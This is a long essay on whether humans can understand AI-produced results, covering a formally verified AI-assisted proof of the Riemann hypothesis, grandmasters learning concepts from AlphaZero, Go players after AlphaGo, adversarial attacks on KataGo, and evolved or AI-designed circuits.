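The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers occur. Mathematicians have a good estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. For one million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). In 1859 Bernhard Riemann found that the error depends on the zeros of what is now called the zeta function, which are the inputs where the function equals zero. These inputs are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Apart from the easy zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, each zero adds a wave to the count of primes, and its real part determines how fast the wave grows. For primes up to *x*, a zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave of height roughly *x*^0.6.

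The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other around ½, so a zero at 0.4 has a partner at 0.6. The waves are therefore smallest if every zero has real part exactly ½, as Riemann hypothesized. Up to 10²⁴ there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes. If the hypothesis is true, the error is around 10¹², ignoring smaller factors. A single zero at 0.6 would make it about 250 times larger.

OpenAI's October release included a 199-page paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This bound allows an error of up to about 10²¹ in the same example. The result astonished number theorists, but they recognized much of the proof. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that the proof used many things people had toyed with but never put together.

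Alpöge's announcement on November 20 reached ½ and covered a large family of related functions as well as the zeta function. He had worked with a version of Anthropic's model Claude from October 6 to November 16. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. He also mentioned an explanation of more than 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but declined to release it because he considered it unreadable slop.

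### The certificate of November 21

The next day, two organizations jointly certified "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports. They were the Lean Focused Research Organization, whose staff develop the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics that Lean users share.

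They had to rule out an altered statement and hidden axioms, the two tricks that users mention in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*. The statement was the easy part to check, because Mathlib already contained a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it about twenty months before the proof. The formal version states that if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor any of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. It excludes 1 because zeta has no true value there and Lean has to assign it one. Alpöge's code imports this definition. A number theorist can read it in a minute, and the people who wrote it had no stake in his proof.

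The certifiers relied on software to check the 17 million lines behind the statement. Lean's kernel could have a bug, and a search through millions of failed attempts might stumble on one. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. The proof passed several independent checkers, and mathematicians outside the two organizations, including Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran it themselves. The certificate could be wrong only if all these programs shared a hidden flaw.

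Alpöge released no paper with the code, so the certificate avoids a problem with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, whose paper and code turned out to contain different arguments. But mathematicians were also left without a proof written for them to read. Kevin Buzzard, who took part in the verification, told Hindustan Times that "we just don't know what the proof is".

People could still use the result. Mathematicians have published hundreds of theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Once the hypothesis was proved, they could delete the "if" without knowing anything about the proof. *On the Fujii conjectures* (Neroli, 2026) uses the Riemann hypothesis for one relative of the zeta function to disprove one 1988 conjecture about primes and prove another. The argument takes the hypothesis as given, so it would be the same whether a proof of the hypothesis took four pages or 250,000.

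Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, though, and wanted a proof mainly for the ideas it would need. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao had said that people prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between old ones. In November, James Maynard thought it was too early to tell whether the proof contained a conceptual breakthrough or mostly used existing techniques.

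### What Alpöge's note explains

Zvi Mowshowitz quoted much of the four-page note in his newsletter, thezvi. Alpöge describes the proof there as descended from Sergei Stepanov's argument about an easier version of the Riemann hypothesis, in which polynomials over a finite number system replace whole numbers.

Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions an equation can have. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, even if each zero is counted by its multiplicity, which is two where the graph only touches the axis, three where it is flatter, and so on. If someone can build a polynomial of degree 1,000 that has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every solution of the equation, then the equation has at most 100 solutions. A higher multiplicity gives a tighter bound, provided the degree doesn't grow too fast.

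Mathematicians test the multiplicity of a polynomial's zero by taking derivatives. At a zero of multiplicity 10, the polynomial and its first nine derivatives are all zero. Whole numbers have no comparable derivative, so the method doesn't carry over to them. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with different symmetries. They chained many lifts together, with each lift standing in for one unit of multiplicity. According to Alpöge, Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts for primes up to *X*, or about a thousand for primes below a million.

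A number theorist can learn from this which old proof to have in mind, where the difficulty was and what replaced the missing ingredient. But she doesn't learn the main point, why a theta lift behaves like multiplicity. The number theorists consulted for Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* couldn't make sense of the outline, and one said that only the Lean code gave any reason to take it seriously.

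Alpöge may not have been able to help them much at that stage. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, he says he knows little about automorphic forms, on which the proof depends. Appel and Haken, by contrast, had designed every test the computer ran, though they could not check their cases by hand.

A second possible proof appeared within hours, when Alpöge's announcement prompted Alessandro Maria Masullo to release an unfinished manuscript of about 940 pages. He had been working on it for a long time, without AI, and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. He says it is far from ready, and at the end of November Datta still described it as incomplete, with gaps in the logic. No one knows whether it can be repaired. If it can, Masullo will be able to tell other mathematicians why he took each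 step.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

In the note, Alpöge predicted that others would simplify the proof massively, "likely immediately". Five days later, on November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two new Lean versions, one of about 300,000 lines and one of about 76,000. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that they preserve the five main claims of the original. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the shorter version the next day.

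The new versions mean that most of the 17 million lines were padding. Alpöge has admitted as much, according to Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026). The same article reports that on November 23 he called the figure of 250,000 pages a joke and apologized for it. I have seen this in one outlet only—

other outlets were still repeating the figure in December, so its status is unclear. It makes little difference to the question of whether anyone could read the proof. At 50 lines to a page, 17 million lines of code fill 340,000 pages.

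A mathematician who read 20 pages a day on 250 days a year, a fast pace for work this hard, would need 50 years to read 250,000 pages. The table shows her reading time for each version, including three attempts to write out the argument in ordinary mathematical language.

| Version | Pages | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean code, 17 million lines | 340,000 | 68 years |
| Unreleased written explanation, as announced | 250,000 | 50 years |
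| Longer Lean version, 300,000 lines | 6,000 | 300 working days |
| Exposition by the rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 | 84 working days |
| Shorter Lean version, 76,000 lines | 1,520 | 76 working days |
| Exposition by Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 | 58 working days |
| Exposition by Rubinstein, unfinished | 265 | 13 working days |

In less than two weeks, the time the task would take fell from more than a working lifetime to a few months. Lean made shortening the proof much safer. Someone who shortens an ordinary proof may cut a necessary step, and a reader has to go through the proof again to find out. Sernau and his colleagues could delete or rewrite anything and have Lean's kernel check the result, so they could shorten the proof without first understanding it.

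For the same reason, shortening the proof is not in itself evidence that they understood it. Sernau's team intended the 300,000-line version for readers, and it is about four times as long as the compact one. Readers need definitions, signposts and some repetition, which add length. The three written expositions are closer to what mathematicians want, but AI did much of the work on them. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini for his and has not yet proved several of the intermediate results in readable form. Root.cz reported that nobody had completed an independent human review of the two longer expositions.

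Rubinstein's exposition does make the argument easier to study. It breaks the argument into 15 steps, and one of the central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,024 is either zero or at least 1,024 in size, so if it is also smaller than 1,024 in size, it must be zero. The proof builds very highly divisible objects, while other arguments limit how large they can be. Read next to Alpöge's note, this makes the connection with Stepanov easier to see, because a nonzero polynomial with many zeros must have a high degree, just as a nonzero whole number with many factors must be large.

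### Olga Holtz's six pages

On December 2 Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, released a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). She reduces the hypothesis to a single inequality about a weighted sum over certain primes, which she samples only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256, .... Each sample at *j*⁴ gets the weight 4*j*³, roughly the gap to the next fourth power, so it can stand in for the stretch of numbers that follows it. Holtz proves that if the total always stays below a certain ceiling, the Riemann hypothesis is true.

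This is because a zero away from the line would add a wave that grows faster than all those from the zeros on the line. Its crests would eventually push the total above the ceiling, and fourth powers are close enough together that sampling at them would catch this. So if the total never exceeds the ceiling, there is no such zero.

Holtz doesn't prove that the total stays below the ceiling, but refers readers to the Lean proof, which uses the theta lifts. As with the four-colour theorem, people follow the outer argument and leave the rest to a machine. But Appel and Haken left the computer a long series of similar checks, and anyone who had understood one had a fair idea of the others. The part Holtz leaves to Lean includes the new mathematics. Her note, which she wrote with help from ChatGPT, is still useful because readers now know exactly which inequality to ask about.

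### Whether compression can produce understanding

An earlier result about the same zeros suggests that when an AI proof is short to begin with, people can understand it and improve on the result. In August 2026 a paper of about 34 pages, Claude (2026), which names the model as its author, showed that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the line, up from a previous record of slightly over 5/12. According to the references in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026), Youness Lamzouri had a new proof by September, and an October paper raised the share to 67.35 percent. In November, *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) gave another proof and traced the two main ingredients to papers more than twenty years old. Ye asks whether somebody could have combined them 26 years before Claude did, which is a question only someone who understands what the proof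 consists of could ask.

This is the best evidence in the episode that people can build on a machine's proof, but it has two weaknesses. First, the ingredients were familiar, whereas Keating's first impression of the November proof was that it had "completely different ingredients". Second, about half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to Quanta Magazine, so a human name on a new proof no longer guarantees that a human found it.

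The same difficulty affects attempts to extend Alpöge's result. On November 29 the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to more families of zeta functions. An independent check found that the code compiled and relied on three outside theorems, which it declared as axioms. Someone still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems. Extending a result used to be good evidence that someone had understood it, but this new formal proof appeared nine days after the original, before any person had reviewed a full written version of the original proof.

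I think people may still come to understand the proof. Much of its length was padding, number theorists badly want to know how it works, and they already have an outline in 15 steps. But a true statement may not have a short proof, and nobody has found one for the four-colour theorem in half a century. AI can keep shortening and rewriting the proof and answering questions about it, but people will still have to read it and find out whether they can reason with what they have read.

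Number theorists have a good way to test that. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied a function that has much the same mirror symmetry as zeta but has zeros off the critical line and can't be written as a product over the primes. Any argument that worked equally well for both functions would have to be wrong, so anyone who claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis can expect to be asked where the argument fails for this one. A person who understood Alpöge's proof could point to the step that fails and explain why it needs the primes. Someone with only the code could try substituting the other function to see which line Lean rejects, but they would then have to work out what that line was for.

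## What chess and Go players learned from programs that beat them

Chess and Go provide unusually well-controlled evidence of what people can learn from a machine that outperforms them. Players meet new cases in every game, because their opponents soon lead them into positions they have never studied, whereas number theorists have to look for a new case to test what they have understood. Researchers can count how often a player finds the best move before and after studying with a stronger program. Tournament rules forbid computer help during play, so any improvement in tournament games has to come from what the players themselves know.

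### Finding a chess idea inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A search uses these estimates to explore continuations before the program moves. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, showed that many concepts human players already use can be read from the network's internal numbers. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives each player's score.

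Their method treats a concept as a direction in the network. When the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The layer the researchers relied on most produces 16,384 of them. A direction is a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

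To find the weights, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had explored and rejected. They looked for weights *v* such that

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺(*t*) stands for the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line and *z*⁻(*t*) for those after *t* moves of a rejected one. If a plan seemed to work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. Among all the weights that fit, they took the set with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero.

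Suppose there were only two activations, and the line AlphaZero chose led to (5, 2) while a line it rejected led to (3, 1). Both numbers are higher in the chosen line, so either could be the reason for the choice. If a second rejected line led to (4, 3), only the first number would still fit, because the second would be higher in that line than in the chosen one. The researchers therefore used several rejected lines for each position, branching off at different moves.

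Most directions the researchers found this way were useless or already familiar, so they filtered them twice. First they checked whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less. This first filter removed 97.6 percent of the directions.

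To check for novelty, the researchers then ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In the main layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts left after the first filter, so fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates passed both.

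### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's strongest. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines, but nobody told them what the concept was or explained anything in words. Finally they solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

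| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The journal version lists the last gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.) Together, the players improved from 25 percent to 47 percent.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed White's bishop directly to the square e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where Black can drive it off by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The detour helps White even though the bishop ends up on the same square, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weaker. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6.

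After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster wrote that the bishop move "is clever as it provokes h6" and that White could then target the pawn with a g-pawn attack. These comments give reasons that would help in other positions, so they show more than memory of the move. On new puzzles for the same concept, this player found two of AlphaZero's four moves, after finding none of the first four. For another concept, which involved putting space ahead of material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the study period but missed it in one afterwards.

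Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, and the evidence supports no more than that. Players did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The researchers report a standard error of 0.12, but this looks too small. Given those counts and a total gain of eleven puzzles, the ordinary standard error across concepts can't be much below 0.3. A gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely by chance, but by a much smaller margin.

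A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. They may have learned only to expect strange moves, and AlphaZero's lines for any hard position might have taught them that equally well. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. They had controlled for this with the student program by training it on random positions as well. Having four more grandmasters study random positions would have provided a similar comparison for people. However, the scores may understate what the players learned, because some of them mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

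Nobody can yet state the concepts in a sentence. The researchers describe one as roughly about manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify. So the grandmasters could explain particular moves and find some new ones, but they could not have written the principle down for a student and would have had to teach it through examples, as they had learned it.

### Professional Go before and after 2016

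Four players are too few to show whether a whole profession has learned something. Go provides better evidence because professionals have recorded their games for centuries and a program overtook them on a clear date. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and free programs of similar strength followed in 2017.

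In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They graded each move using KataGo, a program far stronger than any person. The grade is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance that the move gave up. If KataGo estimates a 55 percent chance of winning after its own best move and 52 percent after the player's move, the player's move scores 97.

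The grades hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The researchers also looked for the move in each game that first produced a sequence nobody had played before. These novel moves began to come earlier in the game, and they got better. Before 2016, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves scored about 0.60 points higher than before and novel moves 1.11 points higher, which narrowed the gap to about 0.1 points. A player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 points per move adds up to roughly 18 percentage points of winning chances against an opponent who hasn't improved.

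Other things happened in Go after 2016, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the programs made players better. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and elite players, describes a natural experiment. Professionals doing military service in South Korea had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their colleagues outside the army did. According to the same review, Choi and colleagues found that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

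### Memorised moves or learned principles

The soldiers' results don't show what the other players had learned, because a soldier without a program can neither memorise its moves nor study its ideas. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) point to a steep rise since 2017 in how often professionals choose the same move as a program, and suggest that people may be copying the programs' moves. But players who understood a program's principles would also agree with it more often.

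Shin and colleagues tried to distinguish memorisation from understanding. About 60 percent of the professionals' moves differ from KataGo's first choice, and these moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 percent of games no longer follow any recorded sequence by move 21. Players responded better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's best move, when a memorised sequence would have run out. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records and dated them just before 2016. If players had copied their new moves from programs, many would have stopped counting as new, but the trend in new moves barely changed.

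These tests rule out the crudest kind of copying, in which a player memorises a long sequence and repeats it. They are less convincing at ruling out the usual kind of memorisation in Go, in which players learn short standard sequences for a single corner and use them in many different games. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, gives two games, from 1916 and 2017, that diverge after three moves and later contain the same five-move sequence. A professional who had memorised a new corner sequence from a program could play it at move 25 in a board position that had never occurred before, and Shin's team would count that as an improvement without memorisation. The tests could also miss a move that a player copied from a different program if KataGo ranked that move second.

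Beheim's analysis of 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024 suggests that the novelty was limited. He found that AI had only modestly changed how players chose their first two moves. The year-to-year change in those choices peaked in 2018 and then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. When he mapped games by their first 50 moves, the years after AlphaGo added no new cluster of openings, whereas young Japanese professionals in the 1930s had invented whole families of them. This is compatible with Shin's finding, because Shin's measure counts any departure from earlier games, however small, while Beheim was looking for new families.

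Together, the studies suggest that professionals now choose better moves in positions they have to judge for themselves, mostly within kinds of opening they already knew. Some of this improvement must come from judgement, because no one can memorise a reply to every position after move 20. It is hard to tell how much from game records, which contain the moves but not the players' reasons.

### A blind spot in the best Go programs

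While professionals were studying with KataGo, Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for ways to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), they trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore only had to learn what worked against this opponent, even if that was not good Go.

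The adversary first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained a new adversary. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

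The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary still won 97.3 percent of games. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary won 72 percent of 50 games. Yet human amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

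The adversary produced game records but no explanation of its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, worked out the strategy by studying the records. Using it without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

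Other players repeated this against several different programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, another strong program, while it examined 100,000 positions per move. The adversary, which had trained only on KataGo, won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero. The conditions differed, so the results can't be compared exactly. Still, a person who knew why the trick worked could adapt it to a new opponent, which the program that discovered it mostly couldn't do.

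### What the repairs achieved

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This soon stopped the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and one of their own, training an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The table shows the results of fresh attacks on each version. A program is harder to beat when it examines more positions per move.

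| Program under attack | New attack | Attacker's wins | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring training, May 2023 | Ring | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo with ring training, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo with ring training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo with ring training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 42% | 65,536 |
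| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 81% | 512 |

The repairs made the programs harder to beat, especially when the programs searched deeply, but each defence worked well only against the attacks used in its training. People find the various rings nearly alike and about equally easy to defend against, and Tseng and colleagues report that people can easily explain the defence to novices. This is good evidence of understanding by the standards of de Regt and of Krenn and colleagues, because people can apply the idea to new shapes and teach it to others.

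Learning about the weakness also made players better judges of AI. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to analyse their games, yet as far as Wang's team knew, no one had exploited the weakness. When KataGo showed a 99 percent chance of winning, players had little reason to doubt it. Now they know that the number may be worthless if there is a ring of stones on the board. When the developers announce a repair, a strong amateur can test it.

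But nobody fully understands why the programs have this weakness. Wang's team traced it to a few parts of one layer in KataGo's network. Tseng's team tried a network with a different design, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect the training method, because a program that plays only against itself may never learn to judge such shapes.

Knowing about the rings also didn't help anyone foresee the gift attack in the table. In that attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would need to take one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. Another round of AI training found this weakness, so although people had become better at judging a known kind of failure, they still relied on a machine to find the next one.

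### Why games are easier to learn from

Pelrine could test his understanding of the strategy by playing a game. If he had misread the records, he would lose, and he could try again the same day. Someone who misreads a step in Alpöge's proof gets no such feedback unless they write their version in Lean or a colleague notices the mistake.

Players and programs also have the same goal, which the rules define exactly. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because a new idea is easier to check there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. Researchers who extracted a concept from a model of biology, for instance, would need laboratory work to find out whether it was useful. Another difference, according to Carter, is that a stronger chess engine can't change how the pieces move, while a stronger scientific system might change the concepts scientists use to describe the world.

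AlphaZero's explanation of a puzzle was also short, usually a main line of about a dozen moves with a few alternatives, which a grandmaster can play through in minutes. By contrast, the shortest Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 76,000 lines.

Even so, human players may remain unable to use some of what AlphaZero does. Its training didn't reward quick wins, so it sometimes chooses very slow plans. It can also defend complicated positions that a person would avoid for fear of a mistake. Grandmasters can't learn to calculate as fast as AlphaZero, so a plan that depends on that speed may be of little use even to a player who understands the plan.

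## Circuits and instruments that work in ways engineers did not expect

A chess player gets little from a plan she doesn't understand, because she has to find the next moves herself. A circuit works whether or not its owner understands it, but engineers may still need more than a design that passes their tests. In 1996, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced a small circuit that was one of the earliest computer-made designs to suggest this.

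### A circuit bred on a real chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small cells that software can rewire at any time. Each cell performs a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

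An engineer would normally use a clock to time the incoming signal, but Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. The chip's cells react within about five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts 200,000 times as long. Many people told him the task couldn't be done.

The search used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells, whose settings fit into a string of 1,800 bits. A desktop computer started with 50 random strings. It loaded each onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and recorded the output voltage. The score was essentially the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program made the other 49 from high-scoring parents, usually by splicing two together, and flipped about three bits in each. Testing took five seconds per string, so 5,000 generations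 took over two weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After 220 generations the best one mostly copied its input to its output, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. At some point the circuits had swapped the two voltages, which did not affect the score.

Thompson found which cells the circuit needed by having a program hold more and more of them at a constant value for as long as the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. One of them did not send its own result to any other part of the circuit, but holding it constant nearly ruined the circuit's performance.

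Each logic cell is a handful of transistors, which draw current from shared wires and disturb their neighbours electrically. Chip designers follow strict rules to keep these effects small, so that they can treat every signal as a zero or a one. The search had no such rules and kept whatever raised the score, including side effects that no circuit diagram shows.

### A light bulb and an open window

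The chip stayed within five degrees of 31°C during the search, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C, the output for the fast tone began to flicker. When he cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for the slow tone flickered instead. Moving the best circuit to another corner of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 percent, though a further 100 generations of search produced one that worked perfectly there. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

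The designer of an ordinary digital circuit knows most of its limits in advance, because she assumes the slowest cells and worst temperatures the manufacturer allows and leaves a margin. Thompson could find his circuit's limits only by testing it. He tried heat, cold and a new position, but a lower supply voltage or ten years of ageing might also have broken it. The circuit also depended on cells that appeared to do nothing in the diagram, because no wire led from them to the output. An engineer who reused one of these cells for another job would have broken the circuit.

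Later probing explained part of how the circuit works. The input is high for half of each cycle of a tone and low for the other half. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the whole circuit settles and stays still. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low again, the output correctly reflects how long the high part lasted, so something must have kept track of the time while every cell was inactive. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced this. One guess is that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere that wasn't designed to store it.

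The rest of the mechanism is clearer. The stored difference changes how one part of the circuit begins to oscillate, and the other parts turn this into a steady voltage. The unconnected cells lie beside the wires that carry these signals and slightly change the signals' delays.

Even this incomplete explanation was enough to judge whether the circuit would keep working. Some circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly and permanently change their behaviour, which a five-second test can't reveal. This circuit returns to the same fixed state every time the input goes high, so a slow drift into failure is very unlikely, wherever the charge sits.

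### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Kaushik Sengupta, an electrical engineer at Princeton University, leads a group that uses deep learning to design radio chips, the parts of phones, car radars and satellites that send and receive signals. At frequencies of tens of gigahertz (GHz, or billions of cycles per second), the shape of the metal on a chip matters as much as the transistors, because a strip of metal can store a signal's energy, split it or radiate it away. One of the group's papers, *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, explains that engineers usually pick a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions until it behaves as required. Sengupta's group instead starts from the required behaviour and looks for any pattern of metal that produces it.

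Their 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, written with colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, represents a layout as a grid of squares that are either metal or empty. Even a 20 by 20 grid allows about 10¹²⁰ patterns, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Accurately simulating every candidate in a long search would be too slow, so the group trained a neural network to predict, for each frequency, how much of a signal entering at one connection comes out at each of the others. An evolutionary algorithm, the same general kind of search that Thompson used, then varied the patterns and kept those with the best predicted performance. According to Sullivan (2025), in *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, this takes minutes, while conventional algorithms may take weeks.

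The group has manufactured and measured several designs. *K-TRAIL* (2026), a paper on generating such circuits with guidance from a simulator, cites the group's report of an amplifier that can deliver at least half of its maximum output power from 30 to 94 GHz. Accounts differ on how these chips compare with human work. Toohey (2026), in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, relays Sengupta's own claim that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. The trade magazine Electronics For You reports more cautiously that the layouts matched those of experienced engineers and sometimes did better.

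Since then the group has used AI for more of the work. Zhou, Karahan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs with Reinforcement Learning*, also let a learning system choose the circuit around the metal, and demonstrated amplifiers between 30 and 120 GHz. *Dall-EM* (2025) uses diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, to produce a layout directly from a target. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, reports that researchers at the University of Southern California have invented a method that can reach designs traditional chip engineering never could.

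Sengupta said of the designs to Sullivan that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." By de Regt's criterion he is right, since nobody can look at one of these patterns and see roughly what it will do. But engineers can calculate what it will do, because the metal obeys Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. A simulator that solves these equations can show how the same pattern would behave at a higher frequency or with thicker metal. The simulation of Thompson's circuit didn't even reproduce its normal behaviour. So engineers know far more about the limits of the radio chips than about those of Thompson's circuit, although they can't say why either design has the shape it has.

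The missing explanation becomes a problem when engineers want to change a design. When an amplifier with a standard layout is too weak at 80 GHz, an experienced engineer has a good idea which strip to lengthen, but if the layout looks like a QR code, she will probably have to run the search again.

Sullivan reports that the AI can also "hallucinate" elements that don't work, and that human designers still have to correct them. Such errors are expected in a search that relies on predictions, because the candidate with the highest predicted score among millions is often one that the network has overrated. Simulating that design with Maxwell's equations can expose the error before anyone pays for manufacture, because the simulation doesn't depend on the network's predictions. Measuring the finished chip then catches errors that the simulation missed. The organizers of a 2026 workshop at IMS,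 a microwave engineering conference, called for "careful, physics-aware evaluation" of these tools.

### A three-kilometre ring for a gravitational-wave detector

Building many gravitational-wave detectors to find the best design would cost too much, so Mario Krenn, who had earlier proposed the teaching test for understanding, searched for better designs in simulation with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari. They published the results in *Physical Review X* in 2025.

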